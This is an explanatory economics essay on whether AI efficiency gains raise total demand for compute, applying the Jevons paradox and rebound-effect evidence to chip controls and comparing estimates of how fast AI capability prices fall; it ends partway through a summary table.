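# Whether AI efficiency gains raise total demand for compute, and what that means for chip controls

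## The Jevons argument, from coal to AI chips

The Jevons paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. The English economist William Stanley Jevons proposed it in 1865 in a book about Britain's coal. Since January 2025, technology executives, investors and some policy analysts have applied it to artificial intelligence. They argue that if each AI task needs less computing, people may run so many more tasks that the world needs more chips. Some analysts conclude that a government that can withhold advanced chips, as the United States has tried to do to China since 2022, would lose little power when AI becomes more efficient, because everyone would still want the chips.

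Compute means computing work. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The word also refers to the chips that do the work. Most AI compute comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that perform many calculations at once.

Developers use compute for training and inference. During training, a program works through a huge body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs improve. The compute needed for a training run doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running the finished model. It takes compute every time a user asks a question, so the total grows with use.

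Companies count and bill inference in tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. A large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one, so doubling the number of tokens does not necessarily double the compute.

An efficiency gain is any improvement that delivers the same AI result with less compute, such as a better training method or a small model that answers as well as an older, larger one. A cheaper chip doesn't count, because it lowers the price of each operation without changing the number of operations.

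### Jevons and the steam engine

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that cheap coal would run out. Optimists replied that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. There was room for improvement, since a good engine of the day got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its fuel. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons called the optimists' reply "wholly a confusion of ideas". He wrote that "the very contrary is the truth", meaning that more economical use of fuel leads to higher consumption.

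Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of plants times the average amount each one burns. If a new type of blast furnace makes the same iron with less coal, the ironmaster's profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron then falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved design saves. Where total coal use did not rise within a single trade, Jevons expected the trade's growth to stimulate other trades that also burned coal.

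Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." The average engine of 1769 raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal. James Watt's engine of 1776 raised 21.6 million, and the average Cornish engine of 1859 about 54 million. Every improvement made some new job worth doing by steam. Jevons named others that were not quite profitable but would become so with a cheaper engine, such as ploughing fields and pumping sewage out of towns to spread on farmland.

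Jevons's most striking figures came from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, and the trade's total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Efficiency is unlikely to explain all of that growth, because Britain was building railways, ships and bridges out of iron in the same decades and would have wanted much more of it even from wasteful furnaces. Jevons showed that efficiency and consumption rose together, but not how much of the increase in consumption was caused by efficiency.

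Jevons also limited the claim to coal used in manufacturing, a restriction that people who cite him tend to forget. He thought Britons could cut household coal use, roughly a third of the total, simply by accepting less comfort. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called the argument for Jevons's larger forecast of national decline "over-strained and exaggerated." *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) quotes that verdict but defends the chapter on fuel economy as a pioneering insight.

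### How large the rebound usually is

Economists now treat Jevons's case as an extreme form of the rebound effect, the share of an expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and a more efficient model that should use 90. If the owner runs the new model longer because each hour of cooling costs less, and it uses 91, then one of the ten kilowatt-hours of expected savings is lost and the rebound is 10%. A rebound of 100% would erase the saving. The Jevons effect, which economists also call backfire, is a rebound above 100%, meaning that the new model would use more than 100 kilowatt-hours. Almost any efficiency gain produces some rebound, and people often cite evidence of rebound as if it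 were evidence of backfire.

For driving and household electricity, Gillingham and colleagues found that the more reliable studies imply a direct rebound (extra use of the improved product) of 5 to 40%, with most between 5 and 25%. When they included what people do with the money they save, the rebound was 20 to 40% in most cases. A driver with a more efficient car, for example, may spend the savings on a flight. Effects on the whole economy are harder to measure, but they tentatively expected the total rebound not to exceed 60% in most cases. That figure combines 30 points from consumer response, 25 from falling energy prices and 5 from faster growth.

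The three economists doubt backfire partly for theoretical reasons. When efficient cars reduce demand for oil, its price drops and other buyers use more. But as long as people buy more at lower prices and producers supply less, this extra use is smaller than the original saving. Backfire therefore has to come through economic growth, as it did in Jevons's account, and they expect that effect to be small. Firms use energy together with labour and machinery and can seldom substitute one for another, so cheaper energy does not make production much more energy-intensive. The historical record cannot show whether backfire has occurred, because energy use and energy efficiency have both risen for a century and nobody can observe how much energy we would have used if efficiency had not improved.

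A later review, *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021), covered 33 studies of whole economies and reported higher estimates. In 21 studies, researchers simulated an economy with and without an efficiency gain, and the average rebound was 58%. The other 12 used a variety of methods, many fitted to historical data, and averaged 71%, with three above 100%. The reviewers concluded that rebound may erase more than half of the expected energy savings. Their limited confidence in the exact figures is justified, because results in the first group ranged from about 12% to over 200% when the modellers varied their assumptions.

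| Review | What it covers | Typical rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Gillingham and colleagues | Consumer responses, including spending of the savings | 20–40% |
| Gillingham and colleagues | Total, by the economists' own judgement | Up to 60% in most cases |
| Brockway and colleagues | 21 simulation studies of whole economies | 58% on average |
| Brockway and colleagues | 12 studies by other methods | 71% on average |

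In that review, two similar modelling exercises gave a rebound of about 30% for the United Kingdom and more than 100% for Scotland alone. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the gap to exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so a cheaper Scottish supply meets a large outside demand, while the United Kingdom as a whole exports little. This bears on AI because the same kind of efficiency gain can save energy in one market and raise total energy use in another, depending on how much extra demand a lower price brings.

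Total use has also risen in practice. Mexico paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Households that replaced a refrigerator then used only 7% less electricity, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more. Gillingham and colleagues, who report the result, caution that the households received a subsidy and that the new machines may also have been better products, perhaps quieter or larger. Efficiency may therefore account for only part of the increase.

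Backfire is unusual in energy, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims it for AI. But the energy figures alone cannot decide the question, because many come from households that already owned a car and a refrigerator and had limited use for more driving or cooling. AI may be closer to the steam engine in its early decades, when many possible uses were just too expensive, but only data on AI can show whether it is.

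### Nadella's post and the first replies

The Jevons paradox returned to the news after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model rivalled leading American systems at a reported fraction of their training cost. On 27 January, shares in American technology companies fell sharply, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on social media, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would soar until it became "a commodity we just can't get enough of". Michigan Public's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) called this a happy spin. Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into data centres, so it had good reason to want investors to believe Nadella's prediction.

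Others with less at stake agreed. The economist Nouriel Roubini, quoted in Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*, expected DeepSeek's advance to "massively increase demand for AI compute", and energy analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley saw several signs that the paradox applied. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, a column from April 2025, compared GPUs to coal and running algorithms to turning an engine's wheel. The columnist was more cautious than Nadella, arguing that more efficient software might raise or lower total demand for GPUs and that it was a mistake to be certain demand would fall. The column added that even if developers needed fewer GPUs to train models, people would find more uses for cheaper models, which would require more GPUs for inference.

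The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* was sceptical of the Jevons argument, though it granted that the logic had some truth in it. Its example was lighting. A Babylonian oil lamp gave about 0.06 lumens per watt and a modern diode gives up to 110, and people responded by flooding their cities with light. (The example shows that people use far more light, but it doesn't include the energy they spend on it, which is what the paradox concerns.) The article said that rebound effects are typically too small to cancel the savings. Whether the Jevons argument holds for AI therefore depends on demand. Cheaper AI will bring in customers who are held back by price, but it will change little for those who have no use for the product. On this point, The Economist cited a Census Bureau finding that only 5% of American firms used AI and 7% planned to.

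That adoption figure dates from early 2025 and is no longer strong evidence. By June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models had risen, and an economist was again citing Jevons to explain why. But higher spending doesn't establish that efficiency gains raised total demand for compute. It could also have other causes, including better models that customers would have bought at the old price, and it doesn't measure how much compute was used.

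*Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), a commentary from the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, reached a similar verdict. The paradox requires productivity to rise, the price to fall as a result, and buyers to respond strongly to the lower price. The commentary found it questionable "at best" that demand for AI would soar to the extent required. It also noted that technology shares were priced for something like monopoly profits, while DeepSeek pointed to a more competitive market in which people could use vastly more AI without enriching the companies that investors had bet on.

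Academic economists also disagreed. Northeastern Global News' *What is Jevons Paradox?* (2025) asked three at Northeastern University. Richeng Piao thought the paradox applied and expected cheaper AI to spread to start-ups, schools and small businesses, increasing sales of GPUs. Philip Hanser thought it too early to say. Higher use would certainly offset part of the saving, and he guessed that it would offset all of it if AI replaced what people were doing, but perhaps not if AI only assisted them. Madhavi Venkatesan found the analogy poor, partly because it ignored environmental costs. She also argued that DeepSeek had economised because American chip controls had limited its access to Nvidia's chips.

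### Two claims in one argument

The Jevons argument, as people now use it, contains two claims that need separate evidence. The demand claim is that cheaper AI capability raises total demand for compute. The leverage claim is that chip chokepoints therefore keep their strategic importance. A chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access to it. Nadella's post, which was about how much AI people would use, made only the demand claim.

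Jevons pointed out that efficient engines would not protect Britain's position, because "other nations can use improved engines as well as ourselves". Once everyone has the same engines, the advantage depends on fuel. In his opening chapter, he wrote that economy in the use of coal throws the advantage "more strongly" to whoever will have the cheapest supplies. His argument closely resembles the modern case for chip controls, which holds that algorithms spread, so the lead belongs to whoever has the hardware.

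Yet Jevons drew the opposite conclusion about Britain, which then led the world in coal. He expected demand to keep rising but Britain to lose its lead, because other countries would mine their own coal and eventually overtake it. So even if efficiency raises total demand, that demand may not give the leading supplier leverage. For chips, the equivalent would be a rival that learns to manufacture its own or finds a way around the controls. Scarcity can also encourage efficiency. Jevons observed that the best engines were in Cornwall and on distant steamship routes, where coal was expensive, and that wasteful engines were more profitable where it was cheap. Venkatesan similarly links DeepSeek's efficiency to scarcity.

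The leverage claim can also be true when the demand claim is false. Even if efficiency gains halved the world's total use of compute, a country would be just as vulnerable to a cut-off as before if it still needed advanced chips for its best models and could neither make those chips nor buy them elsewhere.

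## When an efficiency gain raises total compute

Whether cheaper AI capability raises total demand for compute depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price. An efficiency gain raises total compute if this elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. A few lines of algebra show why, and also show how easily other kinds of growth can be mistaken for a Jevons effect.

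### Deriving the condition

Take one kind of AI task with a fixed standard of quality, such as summarising a contract. Let e be the number of tasks that one unit of compute can perform (here e is a quantity, not the mathematical constant). An efficiency gain raises e. Let w be the price of a unit of compute, such as an hour on one chip, and let m be the seller's markup, so that m = 1.5 means the seller charges 50% more than the compute costs. Each task needs 1/e units of compute, so its price is

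p = mw/e

If a chip-hour costs $2 and produces 100 summaries, a seller who charges 1.5 times cost sells each summary for 3 cents. If a better method produces 1,000 summaries in the same hour, the price falls to 0.3 cents.

Now let Q be the number of tasks people buy and ε the price elasticity. The simplest demand curve has the same elasticity at every price:

Q = A · p^(−ε)

A stands for everything except price that affects how much people buy, such as their incomes and how many of them have heard of the product. Total compute, C, is the number of tasks divided by the number each unit of compute can perform, or Q/e. Putting the three expressions together gives

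C = A · (mw)^(−ε) · e^(ε−1)

In the exponent on e, the −1 reflects the compute saved on each task, and the ε reflects buyers purchasing more tasks at the lower price. If A, m and w stay the same, total compute rises with efficiency only when ε is above 1.

Energy economists use the same result. In *The Rebound Effect*, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006) divide the price of energy by efficiency to get the price of useful work, such as a kilometre of driving. They show that each 1% gain in efficiency changes energy use by a percentage equal to the elasticity of demand for that work minus 1. If the elasticity for driving is 0.1, making cars 10% more efficient cuts petrol use by about 9%.

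The threshold is easier to understand in terms of spending. Customers spend pQ in total, which equals mwC, so total compute is proportional to total spending as long as the markup and the price of compute don't change. An efficiency gain therefore raises compute only if the lower price leads customers to spend more in total, not just buy more tasks. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, reach the same threshold for spending on AI tokens.

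### A tenfold gain

If efficiency rises tenfold, the effect on total compute depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly buyers respond. If they didn't respond at all, compute would fall to 10% of its former level.

| Elasticity | Tasks bought | Total compute | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of former level | 24% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | 63% of former level | 59% |
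| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times former level | 340% |

In the first row, people buy more than three times as many tasks, but total compute still falls by 68%. The engineer expected it to fall by 90%, so about a quarter of the expected saving is lost.

Gillingham and colleagues convert the same elasticity of 0.5 into a rebound of 50%. Both figures are right, because theirs applies to a very small efficiency gain. If efficiency improves by 1%, buyers purchase about 0.5% more tasks, which cancels half the saving. Over a tenfold gain, the elasticity is the same, but the extra tasks cancel a smaller share of the total saving. Rebound percentages for cars and refrigerators, where gains are modest, therefore don't apply directly to AI. Comparing total compute before and after the gain is safer.

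The elasticity for AI could plausibly be above or below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites estimates from about 0.5 to 1.2 for rented cloud computing.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

A lower price moves buyers along a demand curve. Other changes, such as a model becoming more reliable or a large company finally adopting AI, shift the whole curve, so that people buy more at every price. These changes raise A in the algebra.

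Suppose the elasticity is 0.8 and efficiency again rises tenfold. On its own, the gain cuts compute to 63% of its former level. If A also grows fivefold in the same period, compute rises to 3.2 times its former level. Without the efficiency gain, compute would have risen fivefold, so the gain reduced total compute by 37% and there was no Jevons effect. An observer who saw efficiency and total compute rise together might well attribute the growth to a Jevons effect anyway.

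The last row of the table, with an elasticity of 1.5 and no growth in A, also ends at 3.2 times the former level. A researcher who knows only total compute and efficiency cannot distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires an estimate of the elasticity, ideally from a price change unrelated to the growth of demand.

The same algebra applies to Jevons's Scottish ironmakers. Efficiency alone could explain the tenfold rise in their coal use only if demand for iron had an elasticity of about 3. The elasticity would have to be even higher if we include the other costs of making iron, because a given percentage saving on coal would then lower the price of iron by a smaller percentage. A rise in A, driven by railways and shipbuilding, more likely explains much of the increase.

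The two kinds of growth aren't always easy to tell apart. The useful test is whether the growth would have happened without the efficiency gain. If cheap AI leads a software company to design a product that would previously have been too expensive, the extra use should count as part of the long-run price response, even though it looks like a shift in demand. Delayed responses like this are one reason elasticities tend to be larger over longer periods. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of drivers, who at first can respond to a change in fuel prices only by changing their trips, but can later change their cars and eventually where they live.

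### Tokens, dollars and compute

People who argue about the Jevons effect in AI often cite growth in tokens or spending, because companies publish those figures more readily than compute figures. The three measures can change at very different rates.

*AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading tokens on a futures exchange, treats the supply of tokens as the product of several factors, including the number of operations a dollar buys and the number of tokens each operation yields. If operations per dollar double and tokens per operation rise fivefold, the same budget produces ten times as many tokens from only twice as much compute. The table gives four more cases. In each, tokens per task stay the same, and the seller's markup changes only where noted.

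| What happens | Elasticity | Tokens | Dollars spent | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model gives the same answers with a tenth of the compute | 1 | ×10 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Chip-hours become ten times cheaper | 0.8 | ×6.3 | ×0.63 | ×6.3 |
| The seller halves its markup | 0.8 | ×1.7 | ×0.87 | ×1.7 |
| Customers move to a model that needs ten times the compute per token, and use as many tokens as before | – | Unchanged | ×10 | ×10 |

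In the first case, a chart of token use would look like strong proof of the Jevons paradox even though demand for compute had not changed. In the second, compute rises sharply while spending falls. That isn't a Jevons effect either, because cheaper chips are not an efficiency gain. In the last case, compute rises tenfold, but a chart of token use would not show it because token use stays flat.

Compute and electricity use can grow at very different rates. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that computation in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Efficiency nearly kept pace with demand, so the boom in computing added little to the load on the power grid. Compute is the relevant measure for chip controls, but growth in compute does not translate directly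 into growth in the number of chips, because a new chip does more operations per hour than an old one.

### When the price cut comes out of the seller's margin

A price can also fall because the seller accepts less profit. In the formula for total compute, the markup m has the exponent −ε, so a lower markup raises compute whenever people respond to price at all. No threshold applies, because a lower markup does not reduce the compute used per task.

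At an elasticity of 0.8, halving the price of a task raises the number of tasks customers buy by 74%. If the price fell because efficiency doubled, each task uses half as much compute, and total compute falls to 87% of its former level. If the price fell because sellers cut their markup, each task uses as much compute as before, and total compute rises by 74%. Prices alone therefore can't show whether efficiency is raising or lowering the demand for chips.

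The Economist, as quoted by the Kent Clark Center, reported that DeepSeek would charge less than a tenth of what its American rival Anthropic charged for its model. Part of that gap reflected more efficient use of chips, but part may have reflected thinner margins. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the price of a token includes a markup for market power and a premium that rises as chips approach full capacity. Competition can shrink the markup without changing how much compute a token takes.

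A subsidy works in the same way. Hull and Sattath studied a proposal to change how Bitcoin works. Computers now earn new coins by performing calculations that have no other use, and the proposal would instead reward useful calculations, such as the matrix multiplications that AI requires. Competition would lead providers to pass the reward on to users as a lower price. In one of Hull and Sattath's examples, the price falls by a sixth and the quantity of useful computing rises by half, without any gain in efficiency. Total electricity use rises by 20%, even though the wasteful calculations have stopped. AI companies that use investors' money to sell below cost would likewise increase the use of compute.

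A seller can also keep the savings. If a company becomes ten times as efficient and doesn't change its prices, its markup rises tenfold, customers buy the same amount as before, and compute use falls by the full 90%. Competition usually prevents this from lasting, but holding prices steady could delay any increase in demand. Cutting margins can lower prices only until the profit is gone, while engineers can keep lowering costs by finding ways to use less compute.

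### When nobody can get more chips

So far we have held w constant, which assumes that anyone who wants more chips can buy them at the going price. That assumption fits 2026 poorly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Chip output still grows, but mostly on a schedule set by earlier investment, and a higher price today can't speed it up much.

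Consider the extreme case, in which the supply of compute is completely fixed. C cannot change, so the price of compute must move until buyers want exactly the amount that exists. Solving the formula for w gives

w ∝ e^((ε−1)/ε)

where the symbol ∝ means "changes in proportion to". For a tenfold efficiency gain, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Price of a chip-hour | Price of a task |
|---|---|---|
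| 0.5 | 10% of former level | 1% of former level |
| 0.8 | 56% of former level | 5.6% of former level |
| 1 | Unchanged | 10% of former level |
| 1.5 | 2.2 times former level | 22% of former level |

In all four rows, the same chips perform ten times as many tasks. The threshold elasticity is still 1, but the extra demand behind a Jevons effect now raises the price of chip-hours instead of the number of chips. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending on AI more than doubles while the number of chips stays the same.

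This happens because an efficiency gain that moves buyers along the demand curve for tasks also shifts the demand curve for compute. *The Rebound Effect with Energy Production* (Allan, McGregor and colleagues, 2009) explains this shift for energy, and the same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose efficiency and the price of a chip-hour both double. The price of a task hasn't changed, so people buy as many tasks as before, using half the compute. The new demand curve for compute must therefore pass through the point where the price is doubled and the quantity is halved. If demand is elastic (above 1), doubling the price on the old curve would have cut compute use by more than half, so the new curve lies outside the old one. If demand is inelastic (below 1), the new curve lies inside it.

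Allan and colleagues also give a formula for the cases between fixed and unlimited supply. If producers supply 1% more chips for each 1% rise in price and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, a tenfold efficiency gain raises both the price and the quantity of compute by 58%. As supply becomes more responsive, the quantity rises more and the price rises less. During a shortage, a Jevons effect can therefore appear mainly as higher prices for a few years, until new factories open.

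A shortage can also produce what looks like rebound when demand is weak. If supply is fixed, total compute stays the same however elastic demand is, so the rebound is 100% by definition. Seeing every chip still busy after a large efficiency gain therefore wouldn't show that demand was elastic. Only the price would show the difference, since weak demand would make chip-hours cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues found a similar pattern for oil, where the rebound from falling prices was about 30% when supply was fairly responsive, and 76% when supply was very unresponsive and demand was somewhat more elastic.

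A higher price also doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. If the elasticity is 0.8 and A grows fivefold, a tenfold efficiency gain leaves the price of a fixed supply of compute 4.2 times as high as before. Without the gain, the price would have risen even more. When rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip rose by 40% in early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the increase to a surge in demand for new models and coding tools, which may only be a shift of the demand curve. CNAS similarly wrote that demand had "overwhelmed efficiency gains", which implies that the gains were holding demand back.

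The price of a chip-hour matters for strategy because it shows what one more chip is worth to the buyers who just miss out. When the price rises, a government's permission to buy chips becomes more valuable, and the buyers it refuses lose more. CNAS argues that scarcity has given the United States "greater leverage". It also warns that high prices may shut academic researchers out of the market, which would happen without any government refusing them.

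Fixed supply also means that selling more chips to one buyer leaves fewer for others. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, describes "near-total supply inelasticity" in 2026, with some customers offering double the usual price for manufacturing capacity. IFP estimates that if the supply of a particular memory component is fixed, producing 100,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 of its more powerful B200s. If supply were plentiful, exports would have little effect on American buyers, and the case for restricting them would have to depend on what China might do with the chips.

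Over time, high prices also weaken control, because they make smuggling and building rival factories more profitable. They don't affect all buyers equally. In the last row of the table, chip-hours cost more than twice as much, but a buyer who wants the same number of tasks as before pays 78% less.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that elasticity is the same at every price, but in older industries elasticity has usually fallen as the product got cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses nearly the same algebra, with workers in place of compute, to ask whether labour-saving machines reduce employment. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more workers. Later gains reduced employment, and American makers of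 broadwoven fabrics went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011.

Bessen explains the reversal by noting that people have many possible uses for cloth, each worth a different amount to them, and buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. A price cut therefore adds many uses when cloth is expensive, but few when it is cheap, because people already buy it for most uses. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* says that the average adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century, and that most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth.

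The same could happen with AI. Suppose the values of possible tasks are spread evenly between zero and $1, and each task costs 90 cents. People buy only the top 10% of tasks. If efficiency doubles and the price falls to 45 cents, they buy 55%, and total compute rises to 2.75 times its former level. If efficiency doubles again, they buy 77.5%, and total compute falls by 30%. Efficiency doubles both times, but only the first doubling produces a Jevons effect. Wiesner and colleagues expect AI that reasons through problems to be an exception, because more compute keeps improving its answers.

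Assuming a single kind of task can mislead in the other direction. Suppose 90% of compute goes to correcting spelling, with an elasticity of 0.2, and 10% to writing software, with an elasticity of 2. A tenfold efficiency gain would raise total compute by 14%. Software would use ten times as much compute as before, and spelling correction would shrink to a small part of the total. Using the compute-weighted average elasticity of 0.38 would instead predict a fall to about 24% of the former level. A minor use with very elastic demand can come to dominate total compute, so past averages may understate the response to large gains. The formula also leaves out training, which doesn't grow with use.

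A third assumption is that a tenfold saving in compute makes the task ten times cheaper for the customer, but compute is often a small part of the cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers organisations that use AI to evaluate work, argues that the cost of fitting the AI into the organisation and reviewing its output can exceed the price of inference. If compute is a fifth of the total cost of a task, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the total by only 18%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 35% more tasks and compute falls to about 13% of its former level, so there is almost no rebound. The same elasticity would produce a strong Jevons effect if compute were the only cost. For AI that still needs a person to check each answer, this may be the most serious weakness in the Jevons argument.

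The formula also covers only one market. Lemoine (2019) notes in *General Equilibrium Rebound* that all prices across an economy adjust to an efficiency gain. Firms may also replace other inputs, such as labour, with the cheaper resource. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* bases its forecast for AI on this kind of substitution.

Finally, people often improve efficiency because they expect to use a lot, which the formula ignores. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that someone who plans to drive long distances has a reason to buy an economical car. Efficiency and distance driven then rise together even if the lower cost of driving changes nobody's plans. One study they cite found that a standard statistical method that ignored this problem overestimated the short-run rebound for car travel by 88%, although other flaws may have contributed. AI companies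 have the same incentive. A developer that expects a billion requests a day will work much harder to cut the compute for each one than a developer that expects a thousand, so the most efficient models may be heavily used partly because their developers planned for it.

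## How fast the price of AI capability has fallen

Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year, while the cost of using the best models has risen. These findings can all be right because some researchers track the cheapest model that passes a given test, some track the whole range of models on sale, and others track whichever model holds the record.

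### Measuring a capability price

Researchers usually choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and record the lowest price at which any model on the market reaches it. The research group Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on that exam in March 2023. The table lists the models that later matched or beat that score at a new low price.

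| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, including a twelvefold drop in the week between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku. Epoch AI fitted a smooth trend to these drops and estimated a 40-fold annual fall. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold, so the estimate depends on the method even with the same data. The required score was also low, since guessing on a four-option exam earns 25%.

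If a developer trains a cheap model on a benchmark's questions or close copies of them, the model can score higher than it would on new work, making the price of capability seem to fall faster than it does. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) checked for signs of this by comparing how older and newer models of equal estimated capability score on particular benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks compared showed differences, which is consistent with leaked questions but doesn't prove a leak.

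The price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a task takes. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer pays for those steps. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before.

Finally, posted prices may differ from both what sellers spend and what buyers pay. *AI Token Futures Market* argues that providers with spare capacity have sold inference below marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request, to win customers. That account fits poorly with the chip shortage of 2026, but it may well describe earlier years. Large customers often pay less than the posted price. Zhu notes that if their discounts have grown, the prices they actually pay have fallen faster than posted prices.

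### Following the cheapest model

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The study covered April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Prices fell most slowly for performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It is extrapolated from four prices over seven months, during which the price fell 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

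Estimates of the price decline differ even for a single model's level of performance. Demirer and colleagues (2025) report a thousandfold fall in two years for models of GPT-4's class, or about 32-fold a year. *AI Token Futures Market* gives a fall from $60 to less than $1.50 per million output tokens over roughly the same two years, which is only about 40-fold. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4 fell about 210-fold on a general-knowledge test and more than 500-fold in a ranking based on users' preferences. The estimates therefore depend heavily on which cheaper model is counted as GPT-4's equal.

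Epoch AI's later work deals with the problem of token counts by measuring the cost of answering a question. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. The annual factor was 7 to 10 for game puzzles and 16 to 19 for mathematics.

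The summary *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme case. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level is first reached. It initially falls by a factor of 75 per year, but two years later by a factor of 4.7 per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins.

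*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT, found a slower decline. The study calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest posted prices between April 2024 and November 2025. It kept only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones, and estimated how fast cost fell after adjusting for score. Cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The paper summarises this as 5 to 10 times a year, although both intervals are wide. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points the study could not rule out that prices had risen.

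Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their rates are below Epoch AI's earlier range. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, included many more models, and left out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. They also found that the price of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Much of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from which scores the researchers tracked.

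### Price indexes for the whole market

The cheapest model that passes a test may not be widely used, so its price may not show how prices changed across the market. Inflation statisticians usually measure that with a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its own price a month earlier. This works badly for AI because companies seldom change the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and the index doesn't count the improvement.

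Zhu built a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices and a measure of capability estimated from 64 benchmarks. Zhu finds that from January 2025 to July 2026, prices per token fell about 7% a year by the matched-model method and about 40% a year after adjusting for capability, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% for the adjusted figure. The average posted price of the benchmarked models rose over the period, so the whole capability-adjusted decline came from better models entering the market.

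About half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when companies released cheap new models. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip rose sharply in early 2026, which may have discouraged companies from cutting model prices, although Zhu's data cannot show whether it did.

A price decline of 40 percent a year is far slower than the headline estimates based on the cheapest models, but it matches the 1.7-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores.

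| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest tokens from a model that reaches a set score | 9 to 900 times |
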